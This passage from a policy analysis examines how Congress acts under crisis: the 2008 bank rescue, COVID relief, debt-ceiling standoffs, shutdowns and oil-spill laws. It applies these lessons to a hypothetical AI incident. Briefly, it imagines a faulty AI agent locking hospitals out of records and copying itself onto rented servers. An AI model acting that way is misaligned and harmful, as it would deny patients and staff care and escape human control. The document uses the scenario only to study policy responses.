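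Mortgage default rates in members' districts did not predict their votes on the October 2008 bank rescue, though they had predicted Republican votes on a housing law that July. The housing law offered federal insurance for up to $300 billion of renegotiated mortgages. Mian and colleagues found that among Republicans, a one-standard-deviation increase in a district's default rate raised the chance of a yes vote on that law by 12.6 percentage points, and the effect roughly doubled in close races. The housing law promised help to people in trouble, while the bank rescue sent money to financial firms. A tight election race pushed members toward yes on the housing law and toward no on the bank rescue.

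Fifty-eight members switched from no to yes between the two House votes, far more than the 12 that leaders had needed. One Democrat moved the other way, and a Republican who had missed the first vote supported the bill. Good Authority's *Is that a $700 billion bazooka in your pocket?* (2008) counts 33 Democrats and 25 Republicans among the switchers. It offers two explanations, the stock market and the Senate's additions to the bill. Members said that calls from constituents had turned from anger about the bailout to fear about the economy. The additions gave wavering members something to show their constituents.

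Each explanation has some support. Mian and colleagues found that members were more likely to switch if many of their constituents worked in finance, which fits the market explanation. Ramírez found that donations from the American Bankers Association, which had lobbied for higher deposit insurance, helped predict who switched, especially among less powerful members. That fits the other explanation. Nobody can separate the two effects from a single pair of votes. Only 3 of the 16 Republicans who Good Authority had predicted would switch did so.

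The market's reaction was also harder to interpret than the usual account implies. Ramírez shows the S&P 500 dropping nearly 1 percent at about 1:50 p.m. on September 29, just as the bill's failure became clear, so the vote itself did some damage. But stocks also fell after the House passed the bill on October 3. ABC30 reported that the Dow was up more than 200 points during that vote and had lost the entire gain within an hour. Stock prices moved for many reasons, but they gave members a measure to respond to that everyone could see and that was updated every few seconds.

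### March 2020

Congress passed the first COVID-19 relief law in early March 2020. It provided about $8 billion, mainly for vaccines, tests and public health agencies. The second, the Families First Coronavirus Response Act, paid for testing and food aid and required many employers to give sick workers paid leave. Forty House Republicans and eight Senate Republicans voted against it, and Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, brought up an amendment before the Senate passed the bill on March 18 (Congressional Record, *Families First Coronavirus Response Act*, 2020). President Trump signed it that evening.

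The third law, the CARES Act, cost about $2 trillion, several times more than the bank rescue. It sent checks to most households, added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, gave small businesses loans that most did not have to repay, and gave the Treasury about $500 billion to support larger companies and Federal Reserve lending. Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, released the first version on March 19. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so they needed Democratic votes to reach 60.

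Democrats twice refused to end debate on whether to take up the bill. The first vote failed 47 to 47 on Sunday, March 22, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2020). The second failed 49 to 46 on Monday, according to Senate Democrats' *Roll call vote on motion to invoke cloture* (2020). The five senators who missed the Monday vote were all Republicans (Congressional Record, 2020), but even with their support the motion would have had only 54 votes.

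McConnell and other Republicans accused Democrats of holding up relief in an emergency. Democrats said the bill gave the Treasury secretary too much control over the company fund and gave hospitals and unemployed workers too little. By early Wednesday, March 25, the two sides had agreed on an inspector general and a congressional panel to watch the fund, more money for hospitals, and longer unemployment benefits. Several Republicans then objected that the new benefits would pay some people more than their old jobs had. Their amendment failed 48 to 48, but they supported the bill anyway, and it passed 96 to 0 late that day (ProPublica, *Senate Votes*, 2020).

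Senate Democrats named the changes they wanted, got them and voted yes within three days, which suggests they objected to the bill's content. They may also have enjoyed improving a Republican bill in an election year, but the delay was short and the changes were substantial. Similarly, in 2008 the Treasury asked for almost unlimited discretion, and Congress added oversight before agreeing.

House leaders wanted to pass the CARES Act without calling members back to Washington. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, announced that he would demand a recorded vote, so more than 200 members traveled back to make up a quorum. Too few of them supported Massie's demand, and the bill passed by voice vote on March 27, leaving no record of how each member voted. This was close to what Ryan described in 2008, a way to pass a law without anyone having to vote for it, although hardly any members needed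 that protection by 2020.

| Law | Signed | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act | October 3, 2008 | 263–171 | 74–25 |
| Dodd-Frank Act | July 21, 2010 | 237–192 | 60–39 |
| First COVID-19 relief law | March 6, 2020 | 415–2 | 96–1 |
| Families First Coronavirus Response Act | March 18, 2020 | 363–40 | 90–8 |
| CARES Act | March 27, 2020 | voice vote | 96–0 |
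| December relief package | December 27, 2020 | 359–53 | 92–6 |
| American Rescue Plan Act | March 11, 2021 | 220–211 | 50–49 |

The House voted on the December package in two parts, and the table gives the vote on the part that contained the relief.

### The same pandemic, nine months later

In April Congress added money to the small-business program with almost no opposition, but agreement then broke down. In May House Democrats passed a package of about $3 trillion by 208 to 199, and the Senate never voted on it. In July McConnell said that about 20 Senate Republicans thought Congress had already done enough. Millions of people lost income when the extra $600 a week for unemployed workers ran out at the end of that month, but the parties still didn't agree. Senate Republicans offered smaller bills in September and October, and Democrats blocked both on cloture votes of 52 to 47 and 51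 to 44.

Part of the dispute was over what the bill should include. Democrats wanted large grants to state and local governments, and Republicans wanted to protect businesses from lawsuits over infections. The parties could have traded these demands, but many Republicans disliked the grants more than they valued the legal protection. The December deal left out both and provided about $900 billion. Congress attached it to the bill that funded the government for the following year.

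Election politics probably delayed that deal. In October, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin offered House Speaker Nancy Pelosi about $1.8 trillion, and she turned it down. In December, after Joe Biden had won the presidency, she accepted half as much and said that a new president and a vaccine had changed the situation. It looks a lot like she was denying Trump a success before the election. But Mnuchin's offer might well have failed in the Senate, where McConnell had advised the White House not to make a large deal before the election. A vote then would have split his members. He was more willing in December, when he told colleagues that the lack of relief was hurting two Republican senators who faced runoff elections in Georgia.

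Biden asked for another $1.9 trillion in January 2021. Democrats now held both chambers, and they used budget reconciliation to avoid needing 60 Senate votes. The budget resolution passed on February 5, and Biden signed the American Rescue Plan Act 34 days later. No Republican in either chamber voted for it. Some Republicans who opposed it had supported $2 trillion under Trump, though the economy had since improved and Congress had approved $900 billion only weeks before.

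The change reflected the economy's recovery rather than the death toll. COVID-19 had killed fewer than 3,000 Americans when Congress passed the CARES Act and more than 300,000 when it passed the December package. But the economy had improved, partly because the spring laws had worked. Unemployment fell from nearly 15 percent in April to under 7 percent in December, and the stock market passed its old peak in August. In veto-player theory, the first laws had improved the outcome of existing policy enough to return it to the gridlock interval for economic relief. Many Republicans no longer thought that doing nothing was worse than a large new bill.

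### What the fast laws had in common

In September 2008 and March 2020, daily figures showed the harm, and members of both parties accepted them. They argued about remedies, but hardly anyone disputed that Lehman was insolvent or that businesses had closed. The harm also reached every district, so members had little to gain by claiming that it affected only other members' voters. Credit was freezing for employers everywhere in 2008, and by late March 2020 most states were closing schools and shops.

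The president's own administration also made the request both times. That made a veto unlikely and gave the president's party a reason to support the bill, though many House Republicans opposed it in 2008. Which party the president belonged to may matter just as much. In both cases a Republican president asked for a large government intervention and needed the agreement of a House controlled by Democrats, who are usually more willing to spend. When Democratic presidents asked for economic relief, far fewer members of the other party voted for it. Obama's stimulus law, passed in February 2009 during the same crisis as the bank rescue, got no Republican votes in the House and three in the Senate. Biden's relief law got none in either chamber. With so few cases, it is hard to know how much of the cooperation in 2008 and 2020 came from the emergency and how much from having a Republican president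 and a Democratic House.

The laws mostly gave officials money and temporary powers, which let Congress act before anyone knew the right remedy. In 2008, the Treasury asked for authority to buy bad mortgage assets. Ten days after Bush signed the law, the Treasury announced that it would use the money to buy shares in banks instead, which the law also allowed. Under a narrower law, Paulson would have had to go back to Congress in the middle of the panic.

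The last $350 billion of the bank rescue would be released unless Congress passed a resolution to stop it, so gridlock favored the program. When a senator forced a vote on such a resolution in January 2009, it failed 42 to 52, and the new administration got the money. If the law had required a vote to release the money, opponents could have filibustered it, and those 52 senators would have been too few to end the filibuster.

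An expiry date makes a sweeping power easier to vote for, although the date can sometimes be extended. The rescue program was due to end in December 2009, but the law let the Treasury extend it to October 2010, which it did. The *September Oversight Report* (2010) by the Congressional Oversight Panel, a watchdog that the law created, describes a "broad consensus" that the program had helped to avert a more acute crisis. By then, the panel added, public anger was limiting what the Treasury could do with its remaining powers. Voting yes did members less electoral harm than they had feared. The Hill's *A ‘yes’ on bailout doesn’t mean a ‘no’* found that few of those who voted yes lost in November 2008, and that those who did had already been in serious trouble.

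### Regulation took 22 months

The 2008 rescue made few changes to the rules that had allowed the crisis. Harman told the House on September 29 that reform would be a priority for "a Democratic President and a larger Democratic majority in Congress." She was right, and her remark shows why a party might choose to delay reform. The rescue could not wait until January, but Democrats expected to write a stricter law after the election than they could get from Bush before it.

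The Obama administration published its plan for financial regulation in June 2009, nine months after Lehman failed. The House passed a bill in December, and the Senate passed its own in May 2010. Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010, 674 days after Lehman's bankruptcy. The act created a consumer protection agency for financial products, gave regulators a way to close large failing firms, and restricted banks' trading on their own account. Three Republicans in the House and three in the Senate voted for the final text.

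Those three senators had a lot of influence because one Democrat opposed the bill for being too weak, which left its supporters short of 60 votes. Scott Brown, a Republican from Massachusetts, objected to a fee of about $19 billion on large banks and hedge funds, and negotiators removed it. They had also loosened the limits on banks' investments in hedge funds, partly to win his vote. The law required regulators to write hundreds of rules, and they did not finish the one on banks' own trading until December 2013.

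The panic was over by the time Congress took up these questions. The rescue had removed the immediate danger that might have pushed reluctant senators to vote yes, and the spring relief laws had a similar effect in 2020. Congress also had other business, above all the health care law, which took up much of the Senate's time from the summer of 2009 to March 2010.

### Does this only show that spending is easy?

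A skeptic could say that neither emergency is much of a guide to AI, because Congress handed out borrowed money in both, while a law restricting AI developers would take something away from an organized industry. Much in the record supports this objection. The costs of borrowing fall on future taxpayers, who have no lobbyists, and Congress can divide money until enough members are satisfied, as the Senate did with its tax breaks. A ban or a licensing rule is harder to split.

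The financial industry also wanted the 2008 law. Mian and colleagues note signs that financial firms lobbied hard to shape the rescue and get it passed, and their donations were associated with yes votes. In a fight over AI restrictions, similar influence would probably push many members to vote no. Democrats wanted the American Rescue Plan to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, but the Senate parliamentarian advised that this broke the Byrd rule. The bill kept its $1.9 trillion but dropped this new obligation on employers.

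But spending was not that easy to pass. The House voted down the bank rescue even though both parties' leaders were asking for it, and the parties failed for months to agree on relief that most of their members said they wanted. The laws that passed quickly also restricted businesses. The Families First Act, which Congress passed within about a week of its introduction, required employers with fewer than 500 workers to provide paid leave. The CARES Act stopped many landlords from evicting tenants for 120 days and barred airlines that took payroll aid from buying back their own shares. The 2008 rescue limited pay at the banks it helped.

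These restrictions were narrower than a law regulating AI would need to be. The government reimbursed employers for the leave, the requirement expired at the end of the year, and the limits on airlines and banks applied to companies that had accepted public money. Landlords are the best counterexample, since many had to bear a cost without asking for anything in return, but the eviction ban covered only properties with federal backing, and tenants still owed the rent.

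Congress did once pass lasting regulation as part of a rescue. The July 2008 housing law created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, with broad powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But Congress had been arguing about how to supervise the two companies for years, so it already had a design when the emergency came. Bush had threatened to veto an earlier version of the bill over its mortgage insurance program and dropped the threat on the day of the final House vote. Tighter supervision passed because the same bill gave the Treasury emergency authority to support the companies, and few members wanted to vote against that.

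If Congress granted the recall power in the hypothetical hospital bill for only one year, that power would be more like the 2008 rescue than Dodd-Frank, because it would be temporary and leave the details to officials. Developers would still bear the cost, but Congress could soften their opposition by compensating them, as it did employers for paid leave. A permanent licensing system would be much closer to Dodd-Frank. Unless its supporters had a draft ready before the incident, they would probably still be negotiating after the alarm had faded.

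## Deadlines and brinkmanship: the debt ceiling

The debt ceiling, or debt limit, is a legal cap on how much the US government may owe. Congress first set such caps during the First World War so it would not have to approve each new issue of bonds. Congress sets taxes and spending separately, in other laws, and if those laws produce a deficit, the Treasury has to borrow the difference. When the debt reaches the limit, the Treasury can keep paying its bills for a while by running down its cash and by taking "extraordinary measures", such as pausing investment in a federal employees' retirement fund. Officials call the day when both run out the X-date. After that day, the government would default, meaning it would fail to pay its debts on time.

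Banks and investment funds treat Treasury securities almost as cash, so nearly every member of Congress says a default would be a disaster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 13 impasses over the debt limit between 2011 and 2025 (*Debt Limit*, 2026). Congress ended all 13 by raising or suspending the limit, several of them within days of the X-date, when the Treasury would no longer be able to pay all its bills.

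Congress's delays in raising the debt limit are hard to explain. In 2008, some members sincerely preferred no bank rescue to the one on offer. But hardly anyone prefers a default to a higher debt limit, the Treasury announces weeks ahead when it expects to be unable to pay its bills, and a one-sentence bill can solve the problem. If veto players blocked only the laws they disliked, Congress would raise the limit months early and few people would notice.

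### A bad fallback makes a strong threat

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) uses a model of local budgets to explain why a terrible alternative can cause trouble. An official who wants to spend as much as possible proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level that the law fixes in advance, which political scientists call the reversion point.

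A voter who wants the school district to spend 100, and dislikes overspending and underspending equally, will accept any budget up to 120 if rejecting it means spending 80. If rejecting it means spending nothing and closing the schools, the voter will accept anything up to 200. Romer and Rosenthal wrote, "The worse the status quo, the greater this threat".

Until 1987, many Oregon school districts faced a very low or zero reversion point. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

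A House majority that passes a debt-limit increase with spending cuts attached is in much the same position as the school official. A president who would veto the cuts on their own may sign them to avoid a default. But a default would hurt the House majority too, so its threat to allow one works only if the president believes it might do so.

The model explains who gets what, but not why Congress takes so long. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, show that if everyone knows what everyone else wants, the proposer offers just enough to win acceptance, and vetoes never happen. Letting the proposer try again after a rejection makes no difference, because the proposer still makes the same offer at the start. The model can produce delay only if at least one player lacks some information.

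### When waiting pays

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) examines why countries with ruinous deficits put off a tax increase that everyone knew had to come. It argues that each group hoped another would pay most of the tax, and that neither side knew how much the other could bear. The paper uses a model from biology called the war of attrition, in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up. Each animal stays as long as its expected gain from the other's quitting in the next moment exceeds what it loses by fighting for that moment. The longer a rival stays, the tougher it appears to be.

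Suppose the president's party wants a debt ceiling increase with no conditions, and the opposition, which controls the House, wants spending cuts attached. A party gains 10 points if it gets its way and none if it gives in. Each party loses 1 point for every week of standoff because of bad headlines and unsettled markets.

In a hypothetical standoff, the president's party and the opposition each gain 10 points if the other gives way and lose 1 point for every week they wait. At first, each thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other will give way that week. The expected gain from waiting is 2 points, so both wait. After three weeks neither has moved, and each puts the other's chance of giving way at 8 percent. The expected gain from another week is now 0.8 points, less than the 1 point lost by waiting, so one of them gives way. By then the two parties have lost 6 points between them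 in a dispute over 10.

Holding out becomes riskier as the X-date approaches. Suppose that, on the last day, a party that holds out gains 10 points if the other gives way, and each party loses 100 if neither does and the government defaults. Holding out is then worth the risk only if the party is more than about 91 percent sure that the other will give way. Few politicians are that sure, so the parties usually reach a deal.

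But the two parties may not fear a default equally. If the opposition expects voters to blame the president and puts its own loss at 40, it needs to be only 80 percent sure that the president will give in. The party that fears a default less, or can convince the other that it does, gets the better deal. Its demand doesn't have to concern the debt, because a president who would lose 100 points in a default would be better off giving up anything worth 50. When politicians accuse each other of taking the economy hostage, they mean making demands like this.

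The example so far leaves out the voters. In Groseclose and McCarty's *The politics of blame* (2001), Congress and the president know each other's positions perfectly, but voters are unsure how extreme the president is. Congress may then write a bill it knows the president will veto, because the veto will make the president look extreme. According to Cameron and McCarty, this benefits Congress only if voters are uncertain about the president and the president cares more about the policy than Congress does. The model also predicts more of these vetoes in election years.

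Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty tested the prediction that a president's approval rating falls after a veto, and the ratings supported it. This evidence is only suggestive, because a president might also lose support simply because the vetoed bill was popular. If a standoff gains the opposition 1.5 points a week by damaging the president and loses it 1 point a week in other ways, the opposition benefits from waiting even if it is certain that the president won't give way. Only the X-date then gives it a reason to stop.

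Frances Lee's work helps explain why such gains have grown. Lee (2016), summarizing her book *Insecure Majorities*, argues that almost every election since 1980 could have changed control of the House, the Senate or the presidency. Cooperation then makes it harder for a party to tell voters why the other party should go. In the 1980s, junior House Republicans forced votes on across-the-board spending cuts to draw a contrast with Democrats, while senior Republicans on the Appropriations Committee pleaded with them not to ruin a working relationship. Lee told Fitch that a party out of power doesn't need a workable plan of its own, and can oppose a debt-limit increase even though failing to pass one might have horrible consequences for the world economy.

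Both parties have done this. Barack Obama voted against an increase as a senator in 2006 and later, as president, called that vote a mistake. The 2006 bill passed the Senate 52 to 48, and three others passed with 52 or 53 votes between 2003 and 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Votes on Measures to Adjust the Statutory Debt Limit, 1978 to Present* (2023). The minority voted no but did not filibuster, so it could criticize the majority without risking a default. The risk of default rises when the party out of power can stop the bill and is willing to.

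### The episodes since 2011

The table shows how close each of five debt ceiling increases or suspensions came to the date by which the Treasury had warned it might run out of room to borrow.

| Signed | Treasury's warning date | House | Senate | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2011 | August 2 | 269–161 | 74–26 | Ten years of spending caps |
| October 17, 2013 | October 17 | 285–144 | 81–18 | Almost nothing |
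| December 16, 2021 | December 15 | 221–209 | 50–49 | Nothing |
| June 3, 2023 | June 5 | 314–117 | 63–36 | Two years of spending caps |
| July 4, 2025 | August | 218–214 | 51–50 | The president's tax and spending law |

In 2011 Republicans had just won the House, and many new members had promised to cut spending. In July the House passed a bill that would have raised the debt limit only after Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment requiring a balanced budget. The bill had no chance in the Democratic Senate, so it looks like it was written to put the blame on Democrats. The Budget Control Act ended the standoff. According to the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Summary of the Budget Control Act of 2011* (2011), its spending caps and other savings came to more than $900 billion over ten years, and a joint committee had to look for at least $1.5 trillion more. The act let the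 debt limit rise by up to $2.4 trillion in stages unless Congress disapproved, much as the 2008 law had released the last of the bank rescue money.

Three days after Obama signed it, Standard & Poor's took away the government's top credit rating for the first time, partly because of the brinkmanship. The joint committee failed to agree, which led to automatic spending cuts in 2013. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate minority leader, said that Republicans had learned that the debt limit was a hostage worth ransoming.

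In 2013 House Republicans tried again, this time to stop or delay Obama's health care law. The government shut down on October 1, and Obama refused to negotiate over the debt limit. On October 16 Congress suspended the limit and reopened the government. Republicans got little more than tighter income checks on people who received insurance subsidies. All 144 House votes against the bill came from Republicans, so Speaker John Boehner had passed it against the wishes of most of his own members. The following February, the House voted 221 to 201 to suspend the limit again, this time with no conditions. Obama had made concessions in 2011, and his refusal to do so in 2013 seems to have convinced House leaders that they had the weaker bargaining position.

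The 2021 dispute was about who would cast the votes. Democrats controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency, and McConnell said they should raise the limit alone through budget reconciliation, but Democrats didn't want to use that process. In October, 11 Republicans helped end debate on a stopgap increase of $480 billion, which then passed 50 to 48. In December, Congress created a one-time exception that let the Senate raise the limit by a simple majority. Fourteen Republican senators voted to end debate on the bill creating the exception, but five days later none of them voted for the $2.5 trillion increase it allowed.

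Those 14 senators were willing to let the increase happen as long as Democrats alone were responsible for it. An experiment to identify partisan obstruction would keep a bill's text the same and change only which party is responsible for it, and this case comes close to that.

House Republicans got more in 2023. In April they passed their own bill, 217 to 215, and President Biden, who had said he would not bargain over the limit, started to negotiate. The resulting law limited discretionary spending (the part Congress sets each year), canceled some unspent pandemic money, and changed who could receive certain federal benefits. More Democrats than Republicans voted for it in the House (165 to 149).

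In 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. The Washington Times (2025) reported in March that President Trump wanted to use reconciliation to avoid making a deal with Democrats. Conservatives who usually oppose debt-limit increases reluctantly went along with a House plan to raise the limit by $4 trillion. The final law raised it by $5 trillion, to $41.1 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2025). It passed without a single Democratic vote, weeks before the Treasury expected to run out of money. Once the minority could no longer block an increase, the brinkmanship between the parties largely disappeared. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (2026), a group that campaigns for lower deficits, expects that Congress will have to raise the limit again in mid-to-late 2027.

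Some additions to a debt-limit bill may help win votes for it rather than extract concessions. A Congressional Research Service review found that most changes to the budget process in the past 40 years came in laws that also dealt with the debt limit, and noted an argument that such provisions make the vote easier to accept. A member who fears attack ads about raising the debt can say that the same bill controls spending.

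### What the standoffs cost

The immediate cost of these standoffs was small for a government that borrows trillions. GAO estimated that eight impasses between 2011 and 2023 added $107 million to $161 million to the Treasury's interest bill in the first year after it sold the affected securities, with no measurable cost in 2021. In 2012, GAO had put the cost of the 2011 delay alone at about $1.3 billion. The later estimate covers only securities that the Treasury sold during the tense weeks and that came due on or after the X-date. Neither estimate includes the cost of any lasting loss of confidence in Treasury debt.

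The debt at risk was much larger. During these impasses, between $1.3 trillion and $5.9 trillion of Treasury securities matured or paid interest on the projected X-date or in the month after it. In 2023 some traded only "by appointment", because dealers would arrange a sale but not hold the securities themselves.

GAO also found that lending markets reacted less in recent impasses than in 2011 and 2013. Investors had learned to sell the riskiest securities early and to stop accepting them as collateral. These precautions may make the next standoff longer. In Alesina and Drazen's model, delay grows when people adapt to the damage, because they have less reason to end it. Falling stock prices helped push House members to change their votes in 2008, and a market prepared for a standoff sends them a weaker signal.

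The auditors have recommended since 2015 that Congress consider replacing the current process. One option would let the administration raise the limit unless Congress voted to disapprove, so congressional inaction would allow further borrowing instead of blocking it. As of January 2026, Congress had not acted. Each party may want to keep the limit as leverage because it expects to be in opposition again soon.

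### A deadline that Congress missed

Congress also faces a deadline whenever agency funding runs out, and it misses that one fairly often. On October 1, 2025, much of the government shut down. Senate Democrats would not vote for a temporary funding bill unless Republicans agreed to extend expiring tax credits that lowered the cost of health insurance. Republicans said the credits were a separate issue. They complained that Democrats had rejected nearly identical funding extensions 15 times and were holding the government "hostage", according to JURIST's *Trump signs stopgap spending bill to end record 42-day shutdown* (2025).

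At least three quarters of Americans gave each party a moderate share or more of the blame for the shutdown, FireRescue1 reported. Democrats won major elections in Virginia and New Jersey on November 4, and Trump said the shutdown had hurt Republicans. Republican leaders still didn't change their position. Trump instead urged them to abolish the filibuster.

The shutdown ended after 43 days, when eight members of the Senate Democratic caucus gave way. The Senate passed the funding bill 60 to 40, according to CGTN (2025), and the House passed it 222 to 209. Republicans promised a Senate vote on extending the tax credits, and the extension failed in December. Democrats had accepted much the same terms they had been rejecting for six weeks. Alesina and Drazen noticed this pattern in their historical cases, such as France, where the successful 1926 budget program closely resembled one from 1924.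 The Congressional Budget Office expected the shutdown to cost the economy $11 billion permanently, Time reported, far more than GAO's estimate for all the debt-limit impasses it studied.

A default could set off a financial crisis within hours, whereas a shutdown takes weeks to cause airport delays and interrupt food aid. On the first day of a shutdown, soldiers and air traffic controllers keep working, and employees expect to receive their back pay later. In the example, a party loses perhaps 2 points a week after a shutdown deadline passes, instead of 100 at once, so it will hold out if it sees a 25 percent chance of winning 10 points.

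An even longer shutdown affected only the Department of Homeland Security, which went without regular funding for 76 days, from February 14 to April 30, 2026. Trump had used other money to pay airport screeners and other staff. Those funds were within days of running out when the House passed by voice vote the bill that ended the shutdown, according to CBS News' *Trump signs bill funding DHS, ending record-breaking 76-day shutdown*. The temporary money spared workers some hardship, but it probably also prolonged the dispute.

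Congress can also avoid a deadline by extending it. Government funding was due to expire again on December 11, 2026 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). In November, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, said nobody was talking about finishing the annual spending bills, only about an extension into February or March.

### Would an AI incident set a deadline?

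The debt limit forces agreement because both parties expect to suffer, they are nearly certain of the harm, and the losses jump on a known date. An AI incident that has already ended has none of these features. In the hypothetical hospital case, the AI agent locked staff out of patient records for two days, and Congress would barely have scheduled a hearing by the time they regained access. After that, a senator who delays the bill risks criticism and perhaps a worse incident later, but faces no loss on a known date. Each extra week of delay does the senator almost no harm, so even a small chance of winning a concession makes waiting worthwhile.

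An ongoing incident could be different. Suppose the faulty agent had copied itself onto rented servers around the country and was locking more hospitals out of their records every day. Members of both parties would hear from hospitals at home, and the losses would grow until someone stopped the agent. That would put pressure on Congress only if doing so required a new law. If existing law let officials shut down the servers, Congress could leave the matter to them. There would also be no X-date, so the standoff might look more like a government shutdown, with each side waiting to see whether the next week was worse.

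The pressure would also give leverage to a party that worried less about the attacks. That party could refuse to pass emergency powers unless the bill also included something it had wanted for years, such as preemption of state AI laws. The more frightened the other party was, the more it would concede. A severe emergency makes a law more likely, but it also lets a determined minority demand more for its votes.

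Some investors would say that the debt-limit record is weaker evidence than it appears. Market participants told GAO that hedge funds, foreign central banks and others had bought the at-risk securities for the extra interest, and that these buyers might have expected a deal before the X-date. If legislators also expect a deal, brinkmanship seems safe to them, and it is little guide to how they would behave if they thought a disaster might really happen. The small borrowing costs fit this view. In 2013 the yield on the most exposed securities rose to more than five times the main short-term interest rate, but it stayed well under 1 percent a year because that rate was close to zero.

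The objection is partly right, but 13 successes don't show that the risk was low. If each impasse had carried a 5 percent chance of default, Congress would still have had about an even chance of getting through all 13 without one. Each party also holds out because it expects the other to be afraid enough to give way. If both are sure that the other will give way on the last day, neither will, and the deadline will pass without a deal.

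Legislators could gamble on AI for a similar reason. A senator may assume that the developer will patch the system or that the president will step in, much as some members of Congress have assumed that the Treasury would find a way to keep paying. If that assumption cuts a party's expected loss in the example from 100 points to 20, the party needs to be only 67 percent sure of winning to hold out on the last day. The long record of last-minute debt-limit deals gives politicians some basis for that confidence, but they would have no such record for a new kind of AI incident.

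## Disasters without a deadline: why some change the law and others do not

Most disasters set no date by which Congress has to act. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on March 24, 1989, and an oil spill law followed 512 days later. In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and a gun law followed 32 days later. Nine years earlier, after a similar massacre at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, Congress passed no gun law. None of these cases had a deadline, so something else must explain the difference.

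### From event to law

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transportation policy for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes policymaking as three mostly independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think need action. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and the balance between the parties. When the three come together, a policy window opens, a short period when a new law is possible. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs wait for these windows with a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just become urgent.

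A window often opens because of a focusing event. Kingdon used that term for disasters, symbols that catch on, and even policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, limits it to disasters. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same moment. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. He looks for its effects over the following two years.

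Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium holds that policy in most areas hardly changes for decades and then changes a great deal in a short burst. They thought "policy monopolies" kept policy stable, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes as arrangements in which a settled group controls both how people understand an issue and which institutions deal with it. A disaster can break a monopoly, but a monopoly can also collapse without one, as happened with American nuclear power. Baumgartner and Jones found that the small circle of officials and legislators who promoted the industry had lost control by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island that many people blame for its decline.

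Birkland concludes that a disaster can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not guarantee change and rarely supplies new ideas. It mostly affects when a change happens, which veto-player theory does not predict.

### Two oil spills

When the Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil, Congress had been working on an oil spill bill for 14 years. *Oil Spill Compensation and Liability Legislation* (Jones 1989) is a firsthand account by Walter Jones, who chaired the House committee responsible for the bill. The committee held its first hearings in 1975. The bill would have made spillers liable for cleanup and damage, and a fund financed by the oil industry would have covered the rest. The House passed a version in five of the next six Congresses and the Senate passed one twice, but the two chambers never agreed on whether federal law should preempt the states'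 own oil spill laws.

Large spills during those years did not bring the House and Senate to agree on an oil spill bill. The tanker Argo Merchant leaked an estimated 8.5 million gallons off Nantucket in December 1976, and the House passed a bill the following September by 322 to 59. The Senate passed a very different one ten days before the session ended, which left no time to reconcile them. In 1979 the Ixtoc I well in the Gulf of Mexico began a leak that lasted nine months and released more than ten times as much oil as the Exxon Valdez later did. The House passed another bill, 288 to 11. By then Congress had turned its attention to toxic waste at places like Love Canal, New York, and negotiators dropped the oil provisions from the 1980 law that created the Superfund cleanup program.

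Congress acted after the Exxon Valdez spill and three more spills that hit US waters within 24 hours of each other in June 1989. Moorman and Stone's *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* credits all four spills for the unanimous votes that came later. Similarly, every mention of air accidents in Kingdon's interviews came in 1979, after two crashes close together. The House passed its bill 375 to 5 in November 1989, according to the federal ocean agency NOAA. Negotiators then spent months on the remaining disputes. They let the states keep their own laws, which the House had resisted for years, and kept a cap on damages because President George H. W. Bush threatened a veto without one. The Senate approved the final text 99 to 0 and the House 360 to 0, and Bush signed it on August 18, 1990.

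A Republican lawyer who worked on the oil spill bill thought it took so long mainly because Congress had the time (Mulkern 2010, *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*). There was no election in 1989, so members did not have to finish before an adjournment.

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked more than 200 million gallons of oil. The House passed a drilling bill on July 30 by 209 to 193, as Petroleum News reported. Four days later Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, postponed the Senate's version, and the Senate never voted on it.

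The main dispute was over a 1990 cap that limited a company's liability for damages to $75 million. The Democratic bill would have removed it. Republicans said this would drive small companies out of the Gulf, and some Democrats from oil states agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Democrats shelve oil spill legislation until fall*. Democrats and their independent allies held 59 seats, so Reid needed at least one Republican vote even if he lost none of his own. Reid blamed the Republicans. Lisa Murkowski was the top Republican on the Senate Energy Committee, which had unanimously approved a narrower drilling bill in June. In *The Demise of the Spill Bill* (Murkowski, 2010), she complained that Democratic leaders then wrote a new bill of more than 400 pages in private, with unlimited liability and nearly $15 billion in new spending, and left no time for amendments.

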